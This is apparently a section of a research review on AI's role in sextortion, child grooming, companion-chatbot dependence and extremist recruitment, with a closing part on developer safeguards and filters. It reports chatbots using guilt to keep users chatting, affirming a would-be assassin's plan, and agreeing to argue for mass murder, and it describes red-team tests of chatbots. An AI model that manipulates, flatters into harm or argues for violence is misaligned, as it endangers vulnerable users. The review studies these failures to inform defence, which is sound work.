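The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, runs Report Remove with the counselling service Childline. Under-18s can use this helpline to report sexual images of themselves. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026). Analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of these reports, and 394 of those (34%) involved sextortion, up from 23% of a smaller number of confirmed reports in 2024.

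The IWF recorded 175 sextortion cases in 2024 and 397 in 2025, counting reports from all sources, according to STV News' *Number of websites selling child abuse images doubled last year*. By October 2026, that year's figure had already passed the 2025 total, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. The increase may be because more children are suffering this crime, because more have heard of the helpline, or both. Childline's director, Shaun Friel, said that greater awareness and willingness to seek help were a positive side of the increase.

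Boys made up 98% of the sextortion reports to the helpline in 2025, but this does not mean girls are rarely victims. In Thorn's survey, boys were the most likely to face demands for money, while girls and LGBTQ+ young people were the most likely to face demands for more sexual images. Victims of these two crimes may not be equally likely to contact a helpline.

The IWF separately counts reports in which the child believes that at least some of the imagery is fake. Its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. These figures rely on the child's own belief, cover any kind of digital editing and include cases without blackmail, so they do not show how much sextortion involves AI.

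Two surveys suggest that most victims of sexual extortion never appear in helpline statistics. In a 2025 Australian study cited by Xinhua, 11.3% of people aged 16 to 18 had experienced it, as had 20% of teenagers in Thorn's survey. The studies surveyed different groups, so their results are a poor basis for comparing the two countries.

### The rise in AI-linked reports in the United States

NCMEC also runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and technology companies. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. The often-quoted figure of more than 400,000 excludes Amazon's reports.

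Amazon's reports of child abuse images are a poor guide to what offenders do with AI. Amazon made the reports after scanning the data it uses to train AI models and finding matches with known abuse images of real victims. The research centre Stanford CIS relays Amazon's statement that none of the 380,000 reports it sent in the first half of 2025 involved AI-generated material. Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make such reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

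The remaining reports are also very mixed. The table's figures come from NCMEC, except the one for unclear cases, which comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

| AI-linked reports in 2025, without Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| Too little detail to establish AI's role | over 200,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file | over 30,000 |
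| Abuse images that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | about 150,000 |

Half of these reports therefore do not establish what AI had to do with the case. NCMEC says AI-linked reports can involve exploitation through chat, but the published figures do not show how many do. The categories that can be counted concern images, so the total is very weak evidence on whether language models are helping adults groom children.

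Childlight, a research institute on child safety, calculated that AI-linked reports rose by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025. The percentage is correct, but the starting point was very low because NCMEC began tracking these reports only in January 2023. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make AI-made abuse images appear to surge.

The timing of the reports within 2025 is another reason for caution. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives 440,419 AI-linked reports for January to June, or about 60,000 without Amazon's 380,000. If the yearly and half-yearly figures are comparable, the other companies and the public must have sent some 340,000 in the second half of the year. Offenders may have become more active, but the increase could also come from a few companies reporting more, or labelling more of their reports as AI-linked.

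Changes in law and technology affect the CyberTipline's other figures too. Reports of online enticement, in which someone uses the internet to draw a child into sexual exploitation, rose from 292,951 in the first half of 2024 to 518,720 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC has attributed much of the growth in 2025 to a law that widened companies' duty to report, according to Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025). Encryption reduces the number of reports, because companies can't report messages they can't read. Coffren (2025) testified to the US Senate that NCMEC linked an overall fall in reports to encryption and to reduced reporting by a handful of platforms.

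Several reports may concern the same child, and a report about a wholly synthetic image may concern no identifiable child, so the number of reports doesn't equal the number of victims. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in cases involving AI-generated abuse images across 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum, since investigators can't identify every child, but it is much closer to a count of people than the 400,000 reports are.

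### How a companion chatbot can create dependence

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in November 2026 that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) by Children of the Digital Age, an online-safety education group. The figure includes homework helpers and general assistants, so it does not show how many children use AI companions. Ofcom's report *Artificial Intimacy* examines the emergence of these companions. Children of the Digital Age, which wrote a five-part series about the report, compares a private chat with a social media echo chamber because a chatbot may repeatedly confirm what a child already assumes.

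Suppose a 13-year-old boy tells a companion chatbot that his friends ignored him at lunch. It says he deserves better friends. The flattery is pleasant, and no one else is in the conversation to suggest that his friends might not have noticed him. The next day the chatbot asks how lunch went, which none of his classmates did. In a role-play, it plays a girlfriend who waits for him after school. When he stays away from the chatbot, his phone shows a message saying that she misses him.

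Encouragement can help a shy child, role-play can be fun, and memory spares people from repeating themselves. Together, these features can make the chatbot easier company than other children, who disagree, forget things and have their own problems. A child who then spends less time with friends has more reason to return to the chatbot. Loneliness and chatbot use could then reinforce each other, but it is hard to establish which causes the other in any particular child.

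The best evidence on how companion apps pressure users to stay comes from adults. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered roughly four in ten with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for up to 14 times as long, by one measure, as an ordinary goodbye did. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. The experiments measured behaviour just after a goodbye, so they do not show that the tactics create lasting dependence.

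A chatbot's memory may contribute less than the boy's story suggests, since it did not make adults feel closer to the chatbot in the five-day study of relationship advice. A 13-year-old might respond differently over several months.

### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer had killed himself that February, sued the company in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, that the company had designed the product to keep children using it, and that this had led to his death. Families in other states later brought similar cases.

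Character.AI expressed sympathy, said it had added protections for young users, and argued in court that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech covered the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Later that year the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats.

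In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements meant no jury would decide what had caused the harm. A company may settle because it fears losing, but also to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December the company said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of under-18s. The bankruptcy does not settle the question of blame either, because it concerns whether the company could pay its debts.

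The chat records in such cases are valuable evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote without relying on anyone's memory. They can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because of distress, and the chatbot may then make the distress worse, relieve it for a while or do neither. Even if the chatbot didn't make it worse, the company may be at fault for what its chatbot wrote to a child.

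### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages about which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Its examples permitted romantic conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. A spokesman said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

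This is firmer evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit because Meta acknowledged that the rules existed. The document set out what chatbots were allowed to say, though Reuters noted that these were not necessarily the replies Meta preferred. Unlike the Character.AI cases, it shows that a large company had approved a standard that exposed children to harm, but it does not show how many children had such conversations or how they were affected.

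The written rules also make it harder to argue that companion chatbots harm children only by accident. People at Meta decided what a chatbot could say to a child. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation does not require intention, so those decisions could be enough to call the result manipulative, even if nobody at Meta wanted a child to become attached to the chatbot.

### Benefits and mixed results

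Some studies find that AI companions help users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that adults felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no control group, and it probably missed people who had disliked the app and stopped using it. Still, those 30 accounts deserve the same weight as users' accounts of harm.

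Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. A chatbot could also relieve loneliness after one conversation but increase isolation over a month.

None of these studies tested children, who may benefit in ways that adults do not. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17. Those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to ask a chatbot for help as those who had experienced online bullying. A child too ashamed to tell a parent might get sound advice from a chatbot and then report the offender, but might also get bad advice or feel that telling the chatbot was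 enough. How often children ask for help does not show which of these happens.

### Why nobody can test grooming directly

Researchers can't randomly assign children to be groomed, even in a milder experiment. The phishing study on older volunteers could end harmlessly, but deceiving a child into a close relationship wrongs the child even if the researcher stops before asking for anything. Consent doesn't solve this problem, because a child can't fully consent and a parent who warned the child would change the result.

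Surveys can reach victims who never contacted the police, and can estimate how many children have received a threat, what the offender wanted and whom the children told. But, as with fraud complaints, victims may not know that an AI wrote the messages, so surveys measure sextortion better than they measure AI's role in it.

Chat logs from police investigations, lawsuits or volunteers can show how a conversation developed and when it turned harmful. Investigators with access to an offender's device could also establish which messages came from software. However, logs tend to reach researchers or courts when something has gone badly wrong, so a collection of them can't show how often harm happens.

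Researchers can also pose as children and record what companion chatbots say. In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI chatbots and adults using child accounts, an average of more than one every five minutes. These tests show that the safeguards failed repeatedly, but the adults were looking for failures, and an ordinary child might choose different characters and subjects.

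Tests with several prompts reveal problems that a single question misses. Children of the Digital Age describes 180 conversations in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested how ten chatbots respond to hateful beliefs. Mainstream chatbots became more likely to give harmful replies as conversations continued, and among them, companion chatbots posed greater risks than general assistants. Each conversation had at most ten prompts, far fewer than a child might send to a companion chatbot in an evening.

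Researchers can also use test accounts to run experiments on a chatbot's behaviour. They could send the same messages from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 30-year-old, repeat each conversation many times, and compare the replies. This would show whether the chatbot responds differently when an account is registered to a child. To learn whether the difference protects children, researchers would still have to follow real users over time.

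## Extremist recruitment

Extremist recruiters want people to join a cause and eventually act for it. Recruitment overlaps with radicalisation, the process by which someone comes to hold extremist beliefs, but either can happen without the other. Some people radicalise alone and never join anything, while others join a group mainly for the company and adopt its beliefs later. A chatbot could therefore change what a person believes without any group being involved.

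### From exposure to action

Researchers often describe recruitment as a series of steps. A person comes across extremist material, someone from the movement makes contact, and the two form a personal bond. The recruit then drifts away from friends and relatives who might object, and finally does something for the group. Many people drop out, and others skip steps or take them in a different order.

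Gunaratna, Bélanger and Kruglanski's Three-N model instead lists what draws people in: needs, narratives and networks. RSIS's *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* explains that narratives give meaning to a grievance and offer a sense of purpose. The 22-year-old in the third invented case needs to feel that he matters after losing his job. The story of a plot against people like him is the narrative, and the closed group is the network.

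AI could help with every step, but some parts seem to depend on people:

| Step | What AI could do | What seems to need people |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Write and translate many versions of the material | Finding channels that platforms have not closed |
| Contact | Reply to everyone who shows interest | Judging who might be a police informer |
| Personal bond | Send attentive messages every day | Meeting in person and taking risks together |
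| Isolation | Confirm at any hour that outsiders are wrong | Providing new friends to replace the old ones |
| Action | Ask, encourage and remind | Giving the recruit status, and making it hard to back out |

The personal bond may be easier to automate than it seems. In the seven-day friendship experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers trusted an AI more than a human partner, though they believed it was human and it only asked them to install an app. Networks are harder to replace, because a chatbot can praise a recruit but can't introduce him to people who will admire him or miss him if he leaves. A group could fill a chat room with AI accounts to make him think he has joined a movement, but none of the cases below involved this.

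If the petition experiments are a guide, a group may also gain more by urging existing sympathisers to act than by converting strangers.

### Groups that use AI for propaganda

Good evidence shows that extremist groups use AI to make propaganda. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, reports that researchers have found AI-generated material in both jihadist and far-right networks. It also describes a Cambridge University project that interviewed militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. The project found that jihadist groups give their regional branches training and guidelines on generative AI, so the adoption is organised and not limited to a few online supporters. However, the militants' own accounts were mostly about military operations.

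Groups also use the same tools in different ways. A report by VOX-Pol (2026), a research network on online extremism, and the Christchurch Call Foundation compares four kinds of actor: Salafi-jihadists, the violent extreme right, incels (men who resent women because they cannot find a sexual partner) and other violent misogynists, and networks that promote violence for its own sake. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), who worked on the report, warn in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that much AI-generated extremist content falls below the thresholds at which platforms act. Many platform rules target well-known names and slogans or open incitement, so a filter can miss a meme whose meaning only insiders understand.

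None of this shows how many people AI propaganda recruits. A group that can produce ten times as many posts may not reach ten times as many people, since most users may never see the posts or may scroll past them. Measuring the effect would require comparing recruitment with and without the AI material, but groups do not publish membership figures.

Two tests of whether chatbots help terrorists do not fill this gap either. Both concern help for people who already want to commit violence, so they are weak evidence about recruitment. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that about a third of responses from 27 leading models gave a would-be attacker usable help. Models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. Kitson's (2026) *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* reports that the organisation later tested more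 than 130 systems and 60% failed. The earlier figure of a third is a share of responses and the 60% is a share of systems, so the increase does not show that AI has become less safe.

### Chatbots built to recruit

There is much less evidence of extremist groups building chatbots to win recruits. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, warned in July 2025 that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) notes that Hall was trying to anticipate the near future.

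The closest public example may be Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested Arya for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and rated 162 of its 180 replies as high-risk. The test shows that a company can openly offer a chatbot that almost always affirms hateful beliefs, but not that Gab built Arya to recruit for a violent group or that anyone joined one after using it.

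An extremist group might also instruct a commercial model to argue for its cause. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would agree to do this. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful positions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including on mass murder, without any trick to get round its safeguards. Newer models are not always safer, as Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had made such attempts in 35% of cases.

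Kowal and colleagues measured whether models attempted persuasion, not whether it worked. Refusals by commercial models offer limited protection because a group can run a modified open model on its own computers. The technology to build a recruiting chatbot therefore exists, but evidence that a group has used one successfully is missing.

### General chatbots that affirm a grievance

A person can also bring a grievance to a chatbot that wasn't designed to recruit. Training often makes chatbots agreeable, a tendency known as sycophancy. If the dismissed 22-year-old writes that a minority controls his industry, the chatbot may treat his suspicion as reasonable.

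Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that the authorities are better prepared for extremist groups that use AI than for people who have no contact with any group and discuss their ideas only with a chatbot. Investigators monitor public channels, intercept communications and talk to informants, but these methods work less well for finding such people.

The ISD study that included Arya also tested mainstream chatbots. Dukić and colleagues sent all ten systems prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Each prompt came from an imagined user who was beginning to explore such ideas, already held them or was moving towards harmful action. The researchers rated about 1,800 replies for risk on a scale from 1 to 5.

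About one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk. Their average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, still near the bottom of the scale. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation continues, but the last prompts may simply have been harder to answer safely. To confirm their explanation, they would also have to send those prompts as opening messages.

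The risk scores hardly changed as the imagined user moved from early curiosity towards harmful action, although the later prompts called for more caution. Risky replies endorsed a conspiracy theory more often than they directly encouraged violence. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations while identifying where they were heading.

The study is good evidence that ordinary chatbots sometimes affirm extremist ideas, but it involved no real users, so it can't show whether chatbots change people's beliefs. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has published an article that calls radicalisation through chatbots "exceedingly rare". Nobody has a reliable count of cases, partly because the conversations are private.

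### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. News of the case drew attention to his conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) show that his plan was much older than those conversations:

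| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chail visited Amritsar in India, where British troops had massacred civilians in 1919, and later said that the massacre had angered him |
| Early 2021 | By his own account, he conceived the plan to kill the Queen |
| February to April 2021 | He applied to join the armed forces and the defence ministry's police, partly to get close to the royal family |
| 9 November 2021 | He bought the crossbow |
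| 2 December 2021 | He joined Replika |
| 25 December 2021 | Police arrested him |

The chatbot did not give him the idea or the target, and he had the weapon before he first used the app. But the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve in the last 23 days. It said no when he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it reassured him when he asked whether he could act earlier than planned. He told a psychiatrist that the prospect of being with Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

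On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, the chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. He told police that he had remembered those words inside the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned his plan. The same chatbot therefore seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to end it, probably because it responded agreeably to each message without any consistent aim.

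Chail's mental illness makes the chatbot's contribution harder to judge. The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. Hilliard concluded that Chail had lost touch with reality by the day of the attack, but had conceived the plan before he became ill. Chail had experienced imaginary figures since childhood, and came to believe that the chatbot and a female voice he heard were the same person. Dr Brown, who thought he was psychotic, said his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood did not think he was psychotic, but believed the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

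Telangana Today reported that the court sentenced him to nine years, taking his mental illness into account. His case is the best-documented example of a chatbot affirming a violent plan, but it was not recruitment, because no group contacted him and the chatbot promoted no cause of its own. Nobody can tell from the records whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

### Newer cases

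ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Its researchers looked for cases in which AI played a part in preparing violence, so their list shows that such use happens, but not how often chatbots radicalise people or what share of plots involve AI.

Many public details of recent attacks also concern preparation. After the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, Windeler and Rice wrote in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and that OpenAI did not contact local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. They also mention attacks in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland, whose perpetrators may have used AI for planning. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal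 and alleged that he had used AI while possibly planning a school attack.

These allegations suggest that the attackers already intended violence when they used AI in this way, but they do not establish where the intention came from. To find out, investigators would need the full chat histories, including those from before the planning began, and evidence about the attackers' friends, reading and state of mind at the time. A history that starts with an angry question about women and ends with a plan would be more informative than the final messages alone.

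### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation created a benchmark called Elevate to test how chatbots handle the stage before planning. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack online. It worked with Digital Public Square, another non-profit organisation, and tested 11 chatbots.

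The test has three stages:

1. **Scenarios.** The researchers write messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, based on material from public sources. A panel checks whether the messages are realistic. It includes people who help extremists leave their movements.
2. **Conversations.** An AI plays the user and talks with the chatbot over several turns.
3. **Evaluations.** Judges score the whole conversation. The researchers compare human with AI judges and treat the experts' scores as the standard.

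Mackenzie Rice, who helped lead the project, explained the scoring in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). In some scenarios the user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more ideological. For example, if the 22-year-old complains about losing his job, a chatbot that is the first to blame an ethnic group should fail, but one that suggests other explanations or simply asks what happened should not.

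The judges did not always agree on where harm begins, so a chatbot fails a scenario if most of them fail it. This rule is reasonable, but it can hide how much the judges disagreed. If three of five judges fail one conversation and all five fail another, each counts as one failure, although the first is much more debatable. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a political grievance at all might also drive an angry user to one with weaker safeguards.

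Comparing the chatbots is useful because they all face the same scenarios. Developers can also rerun the test on a new version to see whether its replies have become safer.

Elevate cannot show that a chatbot radicalises people, because the simulated user has no beliefs to change. A language model writes that user's messages by predicting what someone being radicalised would write. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, an earlier FAR.AI study, describes such simulations as unrealistic and unreliable for modelling beliefs. Simulation can also distort the chatbot's behaviour, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation.

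Expert review does more to make simulated users realistic at the start of a conversation than later on. An expert can confirm that an opening message resembles those that real extremists have written, but after five turns a real person might have changed the subject, become suspicious or stopped replying. Researchers could test the simulation against chat histories from criminal cases or from volunteers who have left extremist movements. If simulated users responded to chatbots much as the people in those histories had, a chatbot's failure in a simulated scenario would be better evidence of danger to a real person.

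### Few recruits and many false alarms

Violent extremists are so rare that average effects can be misleading. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 could be drawn into a violent movement. Without the chatbot, 20 of those 1,000 (2%) would join. By validating their grievances, the chatbot raises that number to 30 (3%).

Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.0001 percentage points. A persuasion experiment with 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about one susceptible person, so it would almost certainly detect no effect. But ten more people would have joined a violent movement, and one of them could kill many others. These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be zero, but an experiment on the general public could not rule out an effect this small.

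The same rarity makes it hard to find potential recruits by scanning conversations. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of the 1,000. The result then depends mainly on how often it wrongly flags the other 9,999,000 users:

| Share of other users it wrongly flags | Other users flagged | Potential recruits flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 900 | 0.9% |
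| 0.1% | 9,999 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

A detector that is right about 99% of ordinary users would still flag 111 of them for every potential recruit it correctly flagged. The users wrongly flagged might include historians, novelists, journalists and people having a bad day. Of the 900 potential recruits correctly flagged, only about 27 would go on to join, assuming the same 3% rate as the others.

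How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot responds by questioning the user's claims or suggesting someone to talk to, a wrongly flagged novelist loses very little. Reporting 100,000 innocent people to the police would harm many of them and leave officers with little time for the 900. A more specific sign, such as a named target and a date, would justify a stronger response because far fewer ordinary users would write it.

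### Dialogues that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

AI can also weaken beliefs that extremists exploit. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, and the effect was just as large two months later. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which means many participants still believed the theory, though less firmly.

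The effect lasted much longer than most of the changes in policy opinions described earlier. The later *Just the Facts* experiments suggest that it depended on the AI answering people's own reasons with evidence.

A model can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and others had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version gave very similar results. People also rated the AI that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that argued against it.

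Two results were more encouraging. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Truth therefore seems to have an advantage when the AI has to be accurate. But a recruiter would not require accuracy, and a recruit who has learned to distrust outsiders may never agree to a corrective conversation.

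It is also uncertain how well corrective dialogues would work on committed extremists. The participants were volunteers who were willing to discuss their beliefs, and they did not lose their friends by giving up a theory. A member of an extremist group might accept that a claim is false but stay in the group because everyone he knows belongs to it. In terms of the Three-N model, facts can weaken the group's narrative, but they do not meet the member's needs or replace his network.

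ThroughLine, a company that AI developers use to direct users in crisis to support, is developing a tool for people who show signs of extremism. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). In April 2026 the company was still testing the technology and had not set a release date.

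## Safeguards in models, services, banks and telephone networks

A scam, a grooming attempt or a recruitment drive can fail at several points. A model may refuse to write the messages, or a platform or telephone network may block them. The target may find out who is really writing, or a bank may hold the payment. Early safeguards can protect the most people, but they have little evidence of wrongdoing to go on. An unusual bank transfer is stronger evidence, but by then the victim may have trusted the criminal for weeks.

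### Refusing requests and banning accounts

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this works best when the harm is obvious. In a malware case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when no single request revealed the purpose of the work. Scam messages pose the same difficulty, because a request for a warm reply in fluent English could come from someone dating online or from a worker in a scam compound.

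A refusal also doesn't stop the person from trying elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

Developers therefore also monitor accounts for signs of misuse. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The network's requests for help with office work were much more incriminating than a romantic message would have been. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice, and others had it write daily reports estimating how much more each victim could pay.

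Men who clicked on the network's advertisements first reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human workers using ChatGPT joined in later. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but this estimate is based mainly on the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI could not verify their claims.

Companies can find more of these networks if they share what they know. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend similar cooperation between AI developers and social media platforms against extremists, who often use several services.

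Published totals of banned accounts measure enforcement, not the amount of fraud. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. These totals cover all violations, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Mistaken bans therefore affect many people, some of whom may never appeal.

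In the same period, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the American child-protection organisation. Only 193 were in the category covering grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent danger to a child. Most of the others came from matching files against known abuse images. Software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint, but it can't detect a new grooming conversation this way.

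### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Some developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. In 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework and OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as "exploratory".

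The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. When a model reaches an early alert level, the company assesses how close it is to the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. It may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, so one developer's weak safeguards could lower the standard for others. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

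The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion. Its most serious level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Version 2 (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

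The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that OpenAI should still track the risk. He also objected that the framework no longer included persuasion even as a subject for research. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or dealing with it in its other policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does have an entry on harmful manipulation.

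The experiments described earlier give OpenAI's position some support. Conversations typically moved opinions by about ten points, and most of that effect faded within months. This is far from persuading almost anyone to act against their interests. But those results concern existing models, and a framework is meant to provide warning about future ones. By dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI removed a public commitment to check whether future models become more persuasive.

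Neither framework focuses on ordinary fraud. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns large-scale harm, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude most scams, even those that ruined many pensioners. Protection against fraud depends more on the companies' usage rules and everyday monitoring.

### Why filters miss a friendly fraud

Many services also use filters, separate programs that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 simulated conversations of each kind. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days of building trust and stopped before anyone asked for money. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

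| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

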